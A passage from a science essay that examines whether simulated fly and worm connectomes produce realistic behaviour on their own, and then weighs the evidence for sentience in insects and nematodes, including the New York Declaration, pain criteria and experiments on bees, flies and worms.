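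The Transmitter also reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards, to train the parts to work together. But Eon's post describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand, and mentions reinforcement learning only as an alternative. The difference matters because a trained link between brain and body can produce good behaviour from almost any brain.

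### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington showed how much training can achieve in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly, feeding signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. They trained only this network, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies, and left the worm's connections unchanged.

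The result walked much like a fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total, so it cannot have walked because the worm's wiring was suited to walking. Brunton and colleagues concluded that realistic behaviour is no evidence of a realistic brain when a trained network connects the brain to the body.

This is a reason not to treat the walking in Eon's video as evidence about the brain. It does not affect the feeding and grooming results, which rest on experiments in which Shiu's team compared particular neurons in the model with the same neurons in living flies.

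eLife, which published the paper with its reviews in August 2026, called the evidence "solid" but asked for more analysis. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have served as well as the worm's, but they did not try one, and a reviewer asked them to. Other reviewers pointed out that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a rhythm that the output network could use, and that a behaviour such as visual navigation might be harder to get out of them. One also asked how Brunton's team could have known that the model was meaningless if they had put a fly's brain in it.

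Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, tested whether the behaviour survives when the fly's wiring is scrambled. Their network uses FlyWire's connections, which stay fixed while training sets the properties of each neuron and the links to the body. After learning to imitate an existing artificial controller and then practising with rewards, the network could walk, turn and fly.

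The fly's wiring did help. In the hardest turning test, the network's average error was 8.3 degrees, against 13.6 for a version with shuffled connections and 13.9 for a conventional artificial network. But the conventional network, which contains nothing from a fly, still managed the turns. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu's team and most other fly modellers treat it as inhibitory. If Jin's team is wrong, their network walks well even though a large class of its synapses has the opposite effect to the fly's.

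A trained network can also perform a task correctly without working the way the brain does. In a pilot for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), Yad and Nabila trained networks based on the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Networks with 70 per cent of their connections moved held a heading over 40 steps as well as networks with the real wiring. But the activity in four successful networks with real wiring formed a ring, as the heading signal in a fly's brain does, and the activity in 12 shuffled ones did not. Both kinds of network were also fragile. Changing every weight by 1 per cent raised the typical error from 3 degrees to 21.

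### What the wiring does without training

To see what the wiring can do by itself, Minnick and colleagues ran the whole of BANC, brain and nerve cord, without training and with Shiu's constants unchanged. Before putting the network in a body, they tested 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew, and compared each with a rewired version in which every neuron kept its number of connections but got new partners.

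Seven of the 15 passed. For example, sugar made MN9 fire, bitter suppressed that response, and neurons that detect looming objects activated the giant fibre, which triggers an emergency take-off. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's incoming synapses. Some failures had an obvious cause. The giant fibre excites the jump muscle's motor neuron largely through electrical synapses, which the map lacks. When the team added an electrical link by hand, the signal got through.

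Two of the seven passes are weaker than they look. The neurons DNa02 and PFL3 both steer a fly towards the side on which they are active, and they passed because in the model they changed the activity of the leg neurons on the correct side. But they increased that activity, which turns the simulated body the other way. Living flies turn by shortening their strides on the inner side. The model network starts out silent, so the two neurons had no activity to reduce and could only increase it. When the team gave every neuron a little random background input, DNa02 did reduce the activity on its own side, though by slightly less than the threshold the team had set in advance.

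Muñoz Arias ran both BANC and MaleCNS in simulated bodies, also with Shiu's type of neuron, and compared the real wiring with several shuffled versions. The mildest shuffle moved connections to new targets only within the same cell type, while the most drastic moved them across the whole nervous system. Another kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts.

| Function | Female (BANC) | Male (MaleCNS) | With shuffled wiring |
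|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar on the mouthparts | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | MN9 silent after a shuffle across the nervous system, normal after one within cell types |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | In one direction | In both directions | Weaker in most tests |
| Rhythm in the leg circuits | About 3 of 6 legs | About 5 of 6 legs | Almost gone when synapse counts are shuffled |
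| Take-off signal for a looming disc | Never | 20 of 20 runs | Still there after a shuffle within cell types |
| Standing up | No | No | |
| Walking on six legs | No | No | |
| Stable flight | No | No | |

The leg rhythm appeared only when Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with simpler ones with a smooth firing rate. With spiking neurons, at most 5 per cent of 4,320 runs showed any rhythm. Simulated sugar under the feet never activated MN9 in either network, although living flies extend the proboscis when they step in sugar. With only five shuffled networks of each kind, the real network will fall outside their range by chance about a third of the time, so a single row of the table is weak evidence. Agreement between the two animals is better evidence, and they agree on feeding, the joint reflex and all three failures.

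In the feeding result, MN9's activity does not depend on which individual cells connect, as long as each cell type connects to the right other types with the right synapse counts. This suggests that an imperfect map may be enough to copy a fly's reflexes.

The walking result is less encouraging, because to make either fly walk, Muñoz Arias had to add a leg controller, as Eon did, and let a few descending neurons drive it. In flight, the connectome could steer the body and make it climb, but only a controller trained beforehand could keep it in the air. Muñoz Arias suspects that the cause is the same gaps that hamper the worm models, or a simulated body that differs too much from a real one.

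### The fly that followed a smell

The most striking behaviour reported for an untrained connectome is finding food by smell. In nine arenas with walls in the way, Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. The fly with rewired connections reached 18 per cent. When the team switched off the senses and replayed the original leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, the fly reached 2 per cent.

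The fly's turning is less impressive, because the program, not the network, compares the strength of the smell on the two sides of the head and slows the legs on the stronger side. The network supplies a single number that sets how strongly the fly turns, and whether it turns towards the smell or away. The number comes from the output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. It is the activity of those that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. Minnick and colleagues call it "valence", but it is a difference between spike counts and is not evidence that anything feels good or bad. They acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

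Muñoz Arias rebuilt this fly to find out what the network contributed. The copy reached about 23 sources, compared with 30 for the original, and shuffling the connections again cut the score, to about 6. With the steering rule switched off, the fly with intact wiring reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. Muñoz Arias then turned the rule back on and fixed the network's number at 1 in every fly. The intact fly reached 23.5 sources, the shuffled one 22.9, and one without a working mushroom body 24.8. In the male network, whose number Muñoz Arias scaled separately for each version, the shuffled wiring did better than the real wiring.

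So the fly's wiring supplied the tendency to approach the smell, and a few lines of code did the navigating. The original comparison with rewired connections was sound, but it showed only that shuffling the connections changes that one number.

Comparisons with shuffled wiring can mislead in the other direction too. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, used simulated evolution to produce foraging agents with a compressed version of the FlyWire brain. Two standard ways of shuffling connections sent more than 10 per cent of the smell neurons' output directly to the neurons that control movement, compared with 0.012 per cent in the real brain. When Park added the same shortcut to the real wiring, the agents foraged better in all ten repetitions. A shuffled network can therefore outperform the real one because shuffling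 has made the task easier, so modellers who compare the two need to state what the shuffle preserved.

### Smell and learning

Minnick's team also tried to teach its fly to avoid a smell, one of the few attempts at learning in a simulation of this kind. In a living fly, 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond to any one smell, so different smells activate different groups. In the untrained network, 68 per cent responded, largely the same ones for each smell, and they kept firing after the smell had gone. The team traced the problem to one class of neuron in the antennal lobe, where smell signals enter the brain. In living flies these neurons excite their neighbours mainly through electrical synapses, but the model treats all their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation.

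To train each simulated fly, the team switched on a "punishment" signal while the fly was near the smell. While it was on, the signal weakened synapses from active Kenyon cells to certain output neurons, as dopamine does in real flies. Before training, all 20 flies reached the source of the smell. After six sessions, none did, and they turned away instead.

But the flies also turned away when they had been punished without any smell. Most Kenyon cells were firing all the time, so punishment weakened their synapses whether or not there was a smell. The flies learned to connect the smell with punishment only after the team cut the strength of the problematic antennal-lobe synapses to 15 per cent. Even then, the experimenters, not the network's own dopamine neurons, supplied the punishment signal, and the same hand-written steering rule turned the flies away from the smell.

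## Is there a realistic possibility that flies are sentient?

Minnick's team trained its simulated flies with a "punishment" signal, much as researchers train living flies with electric shocks. The evidence on whether shocks feel bad to living flies comes from experiments on living insects. Many of the best-known experiments used bees, so it matters how much of the evidence comes from flies.

### The New York Declaration

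Birch and two other philosophers, Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo, launched *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* at New York University on 19 April 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024), the three had been discussing how much the science of animal minds had changed in 10 to 15 years. They thought that experts took consciousness in fish and invertebrates more seriously than the public or policymakers realised. The statement consists of three claims:

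1. There is strong scientific support for the view that birds, and mammals other than humans, have conscious experience.
2. The evidence indicates at least a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including insects, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and theirs.
3. When that possibility exists for an animal, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal. People should consider the risks to its welfare and let the evidence guide what they do about them.

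The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness had 39 signatories on its first day, according to Quanta Magazine, and more than 500 by early 2025, according to York University, where Andrews works. The organisers accept signatures from people with relevant expertise, such as a graduate education in science, philosophy or policy, according to *Announcing The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. The total therefore doesn't measure opinion among people who study insect brains, though the first signatories included Bruno van Swinderen, who works on sleep and attention in flies, and several leading bee researchers.

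A signer does not have to believe that flies are conscious, or even that they probably are, or call them sentience candidates in Birch's stricter sense. In a background document, the organisers write that the chance is high enough to justify more research and serious thought about the animals' welfare without waiting for certainty. They recommend no policies and set no minimum probability. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent could sign, as could someone who refuses to give a number, but not someone who sees no more reason to suspect experience in a fly than in a thermostat. In a 2017 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser gave two probabilities that fruit flies are conscious, 10 and 25 per cent, the higher being closer to his own view.

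Only two of the ten recent findings in the background document are mainly about insects. One is that bumblebees roll small balls around for no reward. The other is that fruit flies have two kinds of sleep, a quiet kind in which brain activity drops and an active kind in which it continues while the body is still. People do most of their dreaming in a sleep stage with high brain activity, so active sleep in flies suggests that they might dream too. But it could serve some other purpose, such as recalibrating the brain, without any dreaming. Isolation also disturbs flies' sleep. Rockefeller University's *Lonely flies, like many humans, eat more and sleep less* describes how Wanhe Li and her colleagues traced the effects of long isolation to a small group of neurons.

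### Eight criteria for pain

Researchers have a more systematic test for pain than for any other experience. In 2021 Birch led a review for the British government of the evidence of sentience in cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and decapod crustaceans. His team adapted a list of criteria that the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in the 1990s, and the government then added both groups to its animal sentience law. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) lists the eight criteria and applies them to insects. The examples below come from several sources.

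| Criterion | What the animal must have or do | Example from insects |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Heat-sensing pathways in fruit fly larvae and cockroaches |
| Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from several senses | All adult insects |
| Integrated nociception | Neural pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Adults of several insect groups |
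| Analgesia | Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and anti-anxiety medicines, change its response to harm | An anti-anxiety compound makes fruit flies avoid light less |
| Motivational trade-offs | It weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest a central evaluation | Bumblebees put up with heat for better sugar |
| Flexible self-protection | It tends, guards or grooms the injured place | Bumblebees groom a burned antenna |
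| Associative learning | It learns about harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning | Fruit flies link a cue to a shock that comes after a gap |
| Analgesia preference | When injured, it seeks out a painkiller | One test on honeybees, with no sign of it |

No single piece of evidence proves that an animal feels pain. Crump and colleagues compare the method to judging whether an injured dog is in pain. The dog limps, licks the wound, avoids the place where it was injured and seeks out painkillers. Each behaviour has another possible explanation, but together they make pain very likely.

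*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, reviewed more than 300 studies of six orders of insects. Adult flies met more of the criteria for pain than crabs had in the British review.

| Adult animals | Criteria met, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 7 |
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 |
| Best-studied decapod crustaceans | 5 |
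| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 |
| Butterflies, moths, grasshoppers and crickets | 3 to 4 |
| Beetles | Fewer than 3 |

The group calls meeting six criteria "strong evidence" for pain and meeting three or four "substantial evidence". These labels are easy to overinterpret. Bees, which solve puzzles and learn from one another, score lower than flies, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how much each animal has been studied. Fruit flies and cockroaches are standard laboratory animals, while beetles have hardly been studied. The review's finding that no insect convincingly failed a criterion has the same limitation, because there is little or no good evidence for most combinations of insect and criterion.

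The score is also not a probability, and some criteria are more informative than others. In the discussion of Barrett, Chittka and colleagues' *Short research summary* of the review, the insect physiologist Meghan Barrett notes that many philosophers and scientists give most weight to integrative brain regions and motivational trade-offs. Nociceptors by themselves add little evidence, just as light receptors are poor evidence of conscious vision.

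### Weighing heat against sugar

The best experiment on trade-offs used bees. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let 41 bumblebees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders, each on a heat pad and marked pink or yellow. Two feeders always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. Each bee first foraged with all the feeders at room temperature. After a break, she foraged again with the two feeders that always held 40 per cent heated to 55 °C.

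When all four feeders were equally sweet, heating two of them cut that pair's share of the bees' feeding from about 50 to 30 per cent. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees went to the hot ones. The statistical support for this is modest. The sweetness of the alternative feeders mattered more when the other pair was heated, but the P value was 0.039, close to the usual limit of 0.05, and the analysis covered 32 bees.

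The bees were also choosing from memory. A bee cannot tell how sweet a solution is without tasting it, yet the average number of landings without feeding fell from 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last, so the bees had learned which colours or places to choose. A reflex triggered by touching something hot could not produce that pattern, because the bee decided before she touched the feeder. This makes the result stronger than those of earlier trade-off experiments in invertebrates, in which the animals, including roundworms, sensed both stimuli directly.

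The fly evidence on this criterion is simpler. Hungry flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Headless flies can still jump, but hunger doesn't affect how likely they are to do so, so the brain must be adjusting the response. This adjustment is more than a fixed reflex, though it doesn't require the fly to remember two options and compare them.

In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, researchers touched one of each bee's antennae with a probe heated to 65 °C. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees touched with a cold probe or left alone did. This behaviour is weak evidence of pain by itself, because Shiu's fly model showed that a fairly simple circuit can aim grooming at an antenna. The result matters mainly because it refutes an old claim that insects never attend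 to an injured body part.

### Learning and attention in flies

Much of the evidence on learning comes from flies. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a fruit fly can learn to avoid an odour after a single pairing with electric shock and still avoid it 24 hours later. Such basic learning is weak evidence of experience. Trace conditioning is more relevant because the cue ends before the shock begins, so the animal has to remember the cue across the gap. In people, this kind of learning seems to go along with awareness of the link between the two events.

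In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed that flies are capable of trace conditioning with visual cues, meaning they can learn to link a cue to an event that follows after a gap. Learning across a gap relied on different neural mechanisms from learning without one, and a distracting stimulus during the gap disrupted it. This resembles human trace conditioning, since distraction should matter if the fly has to keep its attention on a memory. But a person who learns that a puff of air will follow a tone also learns to blink at the right moment, and nobody has yet shown that kind of timing in an insect.

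*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on attention. When a fly attends to a new object, electrical activity in its central complex, a structure in the middle of the brain, oscillates 20 to 30 times a second. The waking human brain has a rhythm of about 30 cycles a second, which spreads across the cortex when a person focuses. The resemblance is suggestive, but circuits that do quite different things can produce similar rhythms.

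A sharper test would check whether a fly's brain responds when a pattern it has learned is broken. Suppose a person hears CCCA several times and then hears CCCC. The last note is the same as the one before it, so it surprises only someone who has picked up the pattern. In people, the brain's response to this kind of surprise goes along with awareness, so the test might distinguish a conscious fly from an unconscious one. Fly brains respond strongly to a flash of one colour after a run of flashes in another, but human brains respond to such changes even when the person is unconscious. Because research on flies has so far covered only this simpler kind of surprise, Chittka and colleagues recommend the pattern experiment for insects.

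### States that outlast their cause

Pain in people often persists after the injury and changes how they react to other things, and something similar happens in flies. Chittka and colleagues describe experiments in which injured fruit flies became unusually vigilant and reacted to stimuli that had not bothered them before, much as people with chronic pain do. Khuong, Neely and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2019, damaged a nerve by removing a leg and traced the lasting hypersensitivity to the death of inhibitory neurons in the nerve cord. That mechanism is similar to one in mammals, but it lies outside the brain, so it explains why the fly tries to escape sooner but does not show that the fly feels worse.

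Threats also have lasting effects on flies. In 2015 Gibson, Anderson and colleagues at Caltech repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies ran faster and hopped, and feeding flies left their food. The more often the shadow passed, the longer they stayed away. The shadow produced a state that built up, lasted and affected more than one behaviour, unlike a simple reflex. Anderson considers these features the building blocks of emotion but leaves open whether any feeling accompanies them.

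Chittka and colleagues mention that male flies seek out alcohol when they have had no chance to mate, and that seeing dead flies changes other flies' brains and shortens their lives.

### Play and mood

The evidence for positive states came first from bees. Bumblebees repeatedly rolled small balls without getting any sugar for it, and young bees did this more than old ones, as with play in many vertebrates. Researchers later gave fruit flies a spinning carousel, and some rode it, apparently for its own sake. According to Chittka and colleagues, the researchers interpreted this as a way for a fly to train its internal model of its own body. This interpretation gives the behaviour a function but leaves open whether the fly enjoys the ride.

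Other experiments test for moods in bees and flies. Researchers usually teach an animal that one cue means reward and another means punishment or nothing, then show it an intermediate cue. In one version, bees learn that a blue target holds sugar water and a green one does not, and then see a turquoise one. Bees that have just had an unexpected drop of sugar water fly to it sooner, and bees that have just been through a simulated predator attack are more reluctant to approach it. Rats and birds behave in the same way, and two leading researchers on animal behaviour have described such tests as a gold standard for assessing mood in animals.

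*Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers the simpler explanation that unexpected sugar only makes a bee keener on food, so she accepts doubtful options. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this explanation just swaps one emotion for another. Their reply is too quick, because a hungry animal may have a brain signal that raises its readiness to feed, and one can call that signal motivation without supposing that it feels like anything. They make a stronger argument when they cite later work that compared moods, motivation and attention as explanations and still favoured a mood-like bias.

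Martin Giurfa, who co-wrote the critique, was among the first to sign the New York Declaration. A scientist can reject the emotional interpretation of a particular experiment and still think the evidence as a whole leaves a realistic possibility of sentience.

### The insect brain and the vertebrate midbrain

Besides behaviour, the structure of the insect brain is a source of evidence. In 2016 the neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein used it to argue that insects are capable of subjective experience.

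1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and some neighbouring structures below the cortex build a running model of the animal's body as it moves through space. They combine information from several senses with copies of the brain's own movement commands and signals about bodily needs, such as hunger. They then give priority to one need and select an action.
2. This system is enough for a basic form of experience. The cortex adds detail but is not essential.
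3. The insect brain performs the same general task. The central complex tracks how the body is oriented and moving, and the mushroom bodies supply what the insect has learned about which things are good or bad.
4. So insects have a basic form of experience too.

The third step has good support from neuroscience. The circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, which Yad and Nabila modelled, is part of the central complex. The argument's weak points are its second step and a further assumption it needs to extend the conclusion from vertebrates to insects.

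The second step comes from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who pointed to children born with almost no cortex. These children can be awake, smile at familiar people and cry when upset. He took this as a sign that the structures below the cortex can support feeling on their own. Critics can answer that smiling and crying do not require experience, and that such children often have some cortex left.

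Several leading theories contradict the second step. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network spanning distant parts of the cortex broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state, a process their defenders usually locate in the front of the cortex. In recurrent processing theory, consciousness arises from feedback within the sensory areas of the cortex. On any of these views, the midbrain may keep a person awake and help to steer behaviour, but it does not produce experience on its own.

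Blindsight is one of the main reasons to side with the cortical theories. People with damage to the visual cortex can lose all experience of part of their visual field yet correctly guess what is there, avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats in that area. Their midbrain still receives signals from their eyes, so midbrain processing of a sight does not guarantee that the person experiences it. A defender of Merker can answer that a brain that evolved to rely on its cortex may work differently from one that never had a cortex.

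A cortical theory need not rule out insects, because another structure might do what the cortex does in people. Andrews told Quanta Magazine that some structures in the very different brains of birds, reptiles and amphibians seem to function like the cortex. If the theory requires a cortex like a mammal's, it excludes crows and octopuses as well as flies, which is a serious drawback. Crows can report whether they have seen a faint stimulus, and the activity of certain neurons matches the crow's report, not simply what was on the screen. If the theory requires only the right function, researchers have to look for that function in the fly, which Chittka and colleagues list as work still to do.

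The argument also assumes that experience depends on the general kind of computation, not the exact algorithm or the way neurons carry it out. Birch calls this view large-scale computational functionalism. An insect's central complex and a vertebrate's midbrain differ in their details, so the argument fails if those details matter. Birch does not endorse the view, but he thinks it is within the range of reasonable disagreement, so the argument contributes to a realistic possibility of experience without establishing it. Whether the same assumption would extend to a fly brain in software is a separate issue.

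Birch also argues that it would be a double standard to treat fishes as a group while demanding tests of each insect species. He counts all fishes as sentience candidates, including sharks and lampreys, because they share the relevant midbrain structures, although experiments have covered only a few species. Every adult insect likewise has a central complex, which has changed little in some 500 million years. He excludes larvae because their central complex is not fully developed. But one could also be consistent by no longer counting sharks and lampreys as candidates. The stakes are large because there are about 45,000 vertebrate species and more than 20 times as many known insect species.

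### Insects that ignore their injuries

The best-known evidence against insect pain is that insects often carry on after severe injuries. In 1927 Scientific American published a photograph of a dragonfly eating its own severed abdomen. A 1984 paper by Craig Eisemann and colleagues, which many scientists still cite as the case against insect pain, describes a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it and insects that kept putting full weight on a crushed foot. The argument has force because an animal in pain would normally protect itself, as a human with such injuries would.

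The replies vary in strength. One is that people can also fail to react to injury. Soldiers sometimes keep fighting with life-threatening wounds, because the brain can suppress pain. So an animal that doesn't react may still be able to feel pain, but these cases are exceptional in people and seem common in insects. A second is that the observations were mostly anecdotes. Crump and colleagues note that nobody measured the force on the crushed foot. A third is that people have picked the cases selectively. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* points out that male mantises, famous for mating while the female eats them, often fight fiercely to avoid being eaten.

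A better reply is that insects may lack a particular kind of pain and still feel something. Separate nerve centres along the body may handle damage to the abdomen or a leg, while the brain evaluates other dangers, plausibly including heat. The entomologist V. B. Wigglesworth thought that insects were indifferent to cuts but that high temperature and perhaps electric shock could hurt them. He recommended disabling an insect's nervous system before operating on it, and Eisemann and colleagues endorsed that advice.

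Later work has also contradicted parts of the 1984 paper. Rowe, in *The Era Beyond Eisemann et al. (1984)*, summarises a detailed reply by Barrett and the philosopher Bob Fischer. Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* explains that insects have nociceptors, which the 1984 paper denied, and that they lack opioid receptors, which the paper accepted they had. The lack of opioid receptors affects how to interpret the one test of whether injured insects seek painkillers, in which injured honeybees took no more morphine than uninjured ones. Morphine may do nothing for a bee without these receptors, so the result is weak evidence either way.

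### Was the declaration premature?

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau argues in The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* that the declaration's evidence doesn't match its definition of consciousness. The organisers meant phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, but their evidence concerns learning, memory and problem-solving. Blindsight shows that flexible behaviour can occur without felt experience, and headless insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Lau also doubts that there was "wide agreement" to report, since some well-known researchers are sceptical even about rodents, and he fears that exaggerated headlines will damage the field. The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports dissent at the launch too.

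Some of this applies more to the first claim, about mammals and birds, than to the second, which is only about a realistic possibility. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who usually avoids open letters, told Quanta Magazine that he signed partly because the wording was careful and did not try to settle the science by decree. But Lau's main point also applies to the second claim. If learning and memory are no evidence of experience at all, then finding them in many insects does not establish a realistic possibility that insects are sentient.

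The organisers answer that evidence can raise a probability without being decisive, as a symptom raises the probability of a disease without proving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives flies a 10 per cent chance of being conscious and thinks a conscious insect is twice as likely as an unconscious one to manage trace conditioning. When flies pass the test, the odds double from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 18 per cent. If she thought both kinds of insect equally likely to pass, it would stay at 10 per cent. The disagreement is about the ratio between these two likelihoods of passing. Lau can be read as saying that nobody knows this ratio, and he is right that blindsight pushes it towards one.

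Multiplying the effects of the eight criteria can also overstate the case for fly sentience, because the criteria are not independent evidence. Trace conditioning, attention and flexible choice, for example, might all come from a brain that is good at learning.

### Behaviour without experience

Critics also explain insect behaviour without appealing to experience. The best example is learned helplessness, which Chittka and colleagues raise themselves. Animals that cannot escape repeated shocks eventually stop trying, even when escape becomes possible. This looks like despair, but rats with severed spinal cords show it in the parts of the body cut off from the brain, and so do headless cockroaches. Behaviour that looks like misery can therefore come from circuits that nobody thinks are miserable. Chittka and colleagues reply that antidepressants relieve the state in some intact insects and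 would be unlikely to do so in a body without a connected brain. If that is right, the intact insect has something that the headless one lacks, though it could be a change in brain chemistry that isn't felt.

An evolutionary argument goes further and is based on energy use. Neurons use energy, and an insect has little to spare. If simple circuits can produce useful responses to damage, as simple artificial systems suggest, natural selection would not favor additional neurons for feelings. This argument assumes that experience requires additional neurons. If experience instead comes with a certain way of combining and weighing information, then an insect that needs to weigh hunger against heat already has the circuitry for it. The argument therefore depends on what experience is, a question on which the cortical and midbrain theories differ.

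Among insects, Birch is surest that bees and fruit flies are sentience candidates. He calls extending that status to all other adult insects a delicate decision on which expert panels could easily differ. A more cautious classification he considers would move sharks, lampreys and most insects to the class of investigation priorities, but would keep bees and fruit flies as candidates.

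## Is the evidence for worms weaker?

The New York Declaration does not name nematodes, the group of roundworms that includes *C. elegans*. Its phrase "many invertebrates" could include worms, but its organisers did not claim that it does. Yet worms score surprisingly well on the lists of sentience markers that researchers apply to crabs and flies, and scientists and philosophers disagree about whether this supports worm sentience or casts doubt on the lists.

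### The case for the worm

*The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023) collects the evidence for sentience in worms. Worms have receptors for harsh touch, damaging heat and noxious chemicals. They also have an opioid system related to the mammalian one, whereas insects lack opioid receptors.

Worms also learn about good and bad things. A worm normally crawls towards salt, but after 15 minutes or more in salt without food, it avoids salt for a few minutes. After an electric shock, worms speed up and ignore food for a while. The researchers who found this effect called it "a form of emotion, akin to fear".

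Worms have states that look like sleep. For about two hours at the end of each larval stage, a worm lies still and is hard to rouse, and about three quarters of the neurons that are active in waking fall silent. Worms that miss this sleep make up for it. In waking worms, activity across the brain follows a repeating pattern that matches crawling, reversing and turning. The pattern continues when researchers silence a neuron that helps to produce the movement, so it is not just a by-product of moving.

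Becerra and colleagues compare this evidence with six proposed requirements for consciousness. They answer "yes" for distinct global states and for combining information, "perhaps" for a flexible sense of good and bad and for a sense of self, and "not known" for representing objects and for selective attention. The second "yes" rests partly on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to phi, a measure of how much a system's parts do together beyond what they do separately. Nobody can calculate phi directly for a worm, because even if each of its 302 neurons had only two states, there would be about 8 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. One team simulated a version of the network reduced to six nodes and got a positive value for a substitute measure. This is weak evidence, because on this theory feedback between parts is enough to give a positive phi, and many simple systems have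 feedback.

Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) conclude in *What if worms were sentient?* that the worm meets five of the eight pain criteria, as many as the best-studied crabs and lobsters and more than bees. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine made a similar comparison in 2020 and used it to argue against the criteria. She assumed that worms are not conscious and inferred that nociceptors, motivational trade-offs and associative learning cannot be valid markers.

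The tally overstates the evidence for worms because it gives full credit for the simplest version of each ability. Birch accepts only the first criterion, nociceptors. He points out that even a single neuron taken from a sea slug can learn to fire more often after a reward, so the simplest kinds of learning are weak evidence of experience. Flies pass a more demanding test, trace conditioning, but Becerra and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which worms failed it.

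### A hungry worm at a drying barrier

The most contested evidence comes from an experiment in which worms had to choose between safety and food. Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, drew a ring of concentrated fructose, one centimetre across, on a plate of jelly. Sugar this strong draws water out of a worm and can kill it. Outside the ring they placed two drops of diacetyl, which smells like food to worms. They put ten worms in the middle and counted how many had left after 15 minutes.

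| Worms | Fructose (moles per litre) | Food smell outside | Share that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 2 | No | About 30% |
| Fed | 2 | Yes | 80% |
| Fed | 3 | Yes | Almost none |
| One hour without food | 3 | Yes | About 50% |
| Five hours without food | 3 | Yes | More still |

Mutants that could not smell diacetyl left the weaker ring no more often when diacetyl was present, so the smell drew the other worms out. Hunger therefore changed how much danger a worm would accept for the same smell. This resembles the behavior of bumblebees that put up with heat for better sugar, or of a person who walks through a storm to a restaurant only when hungry enough.

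Ghosh and colleagues then traced how hunger has this effect. Three pairs of neurons do most of the work:

1. The ASH neurons detect the drying solution, and the AWA neurons detect the diacetyl.
2. Both signals reach the RIM neurons through other cells. Danger excites RIM, and the food smell inhibits it. An active RIM makes the worm more likely to back away.
3. RIM also releases tyramine, the modulator that helps worms steer by smell. The tyramine drifts to ASH and makes it more sensitive to the sugar. ASH then excites RIM more strongly, so the alarm builds up over several minutes.
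4. Hunger inhibits RIM. With less tyramine, ASH stays less sensitive, and the worm is more likely to push through.

The team tested this account by interfering with the loop at several points. Fed mutants without the tyramine receptor crossed the strong ring about as often as hungry normal worms, and going an hour without food did not change that. When the team added tyramine to the plate, hungry normal worms stayed inside the ring, as fed ones do. Silencing RIM made about half of the fed worms leave. Without a food smell, the fed mutants avoided the ring normally, so the loop matters most when a worm faces danger and food together.

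The team also simulated a worm with only five neurons: ASH, AWA, RIM and two that bend the body. They adjusted it to match fed worms and then imitated hunger by inhibiting RIM. The simulated worms crossed more often, in roughly the same pattern as the living ones.

### Why Birch stops short of candidacy

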